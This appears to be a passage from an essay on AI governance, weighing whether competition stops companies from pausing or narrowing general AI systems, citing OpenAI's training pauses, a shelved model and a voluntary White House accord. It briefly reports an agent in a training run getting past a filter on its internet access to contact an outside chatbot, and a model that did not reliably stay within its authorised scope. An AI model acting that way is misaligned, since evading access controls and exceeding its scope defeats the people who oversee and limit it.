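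OpenAI's behaviour fits the objection less well. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models, and any evaluation or use of them that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

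OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

Competition therefore did not prevent OpenAI from giving up time and a product launch. But OpenAI acted after its own systems had misbehaved, when continuing might have harmed it more than stopping. Customers are also less likely to want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so safety and profit both favoured stopping. Gwern's argument allows for this, since he expects companies to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse than tools. A limit would be harder to keep for a model that works well, earns a lot of money and carries a risk that has not yet become apparent. Anthropic's old pledge might have covered such a model, but its new policy makes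 a pause depend on how close its competitors are.

In the White House accord of 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor could make it harder for a company to hide a problem. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could break it to get ahead of a rival without legal penalty.

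#### Slowing down and limiting generality

People easily confuse pausing development with limiting a system's generality because they describe both as restraint. A pause delays a system but doesn't make it any narrower, and a company could build a narrow system without any delay.

OpenAI's pauses were mostly of the first kind. The company said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and did not promise that the resulting models would cover fewer domains. In the September pause, OpenAI also stopped its most capable models from using tools, which temporarily reduced their autonomy and power. Whether the shelved model was delayed or cancelled depends on what OpenAI does next. The accord sets no maximum for capability, generality or autonomy.

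A delay can still be valuable to someone whose main worry is generality, because it gives researchers time to find out whether narrower systems would do the same work, and governments time to decide whether to require them. But companies have little reason to spend the delay testing narrower systems if a general model will earn more when it ends. Aguirre's liability rules would give them more reason by making the general model more expensive to sell.
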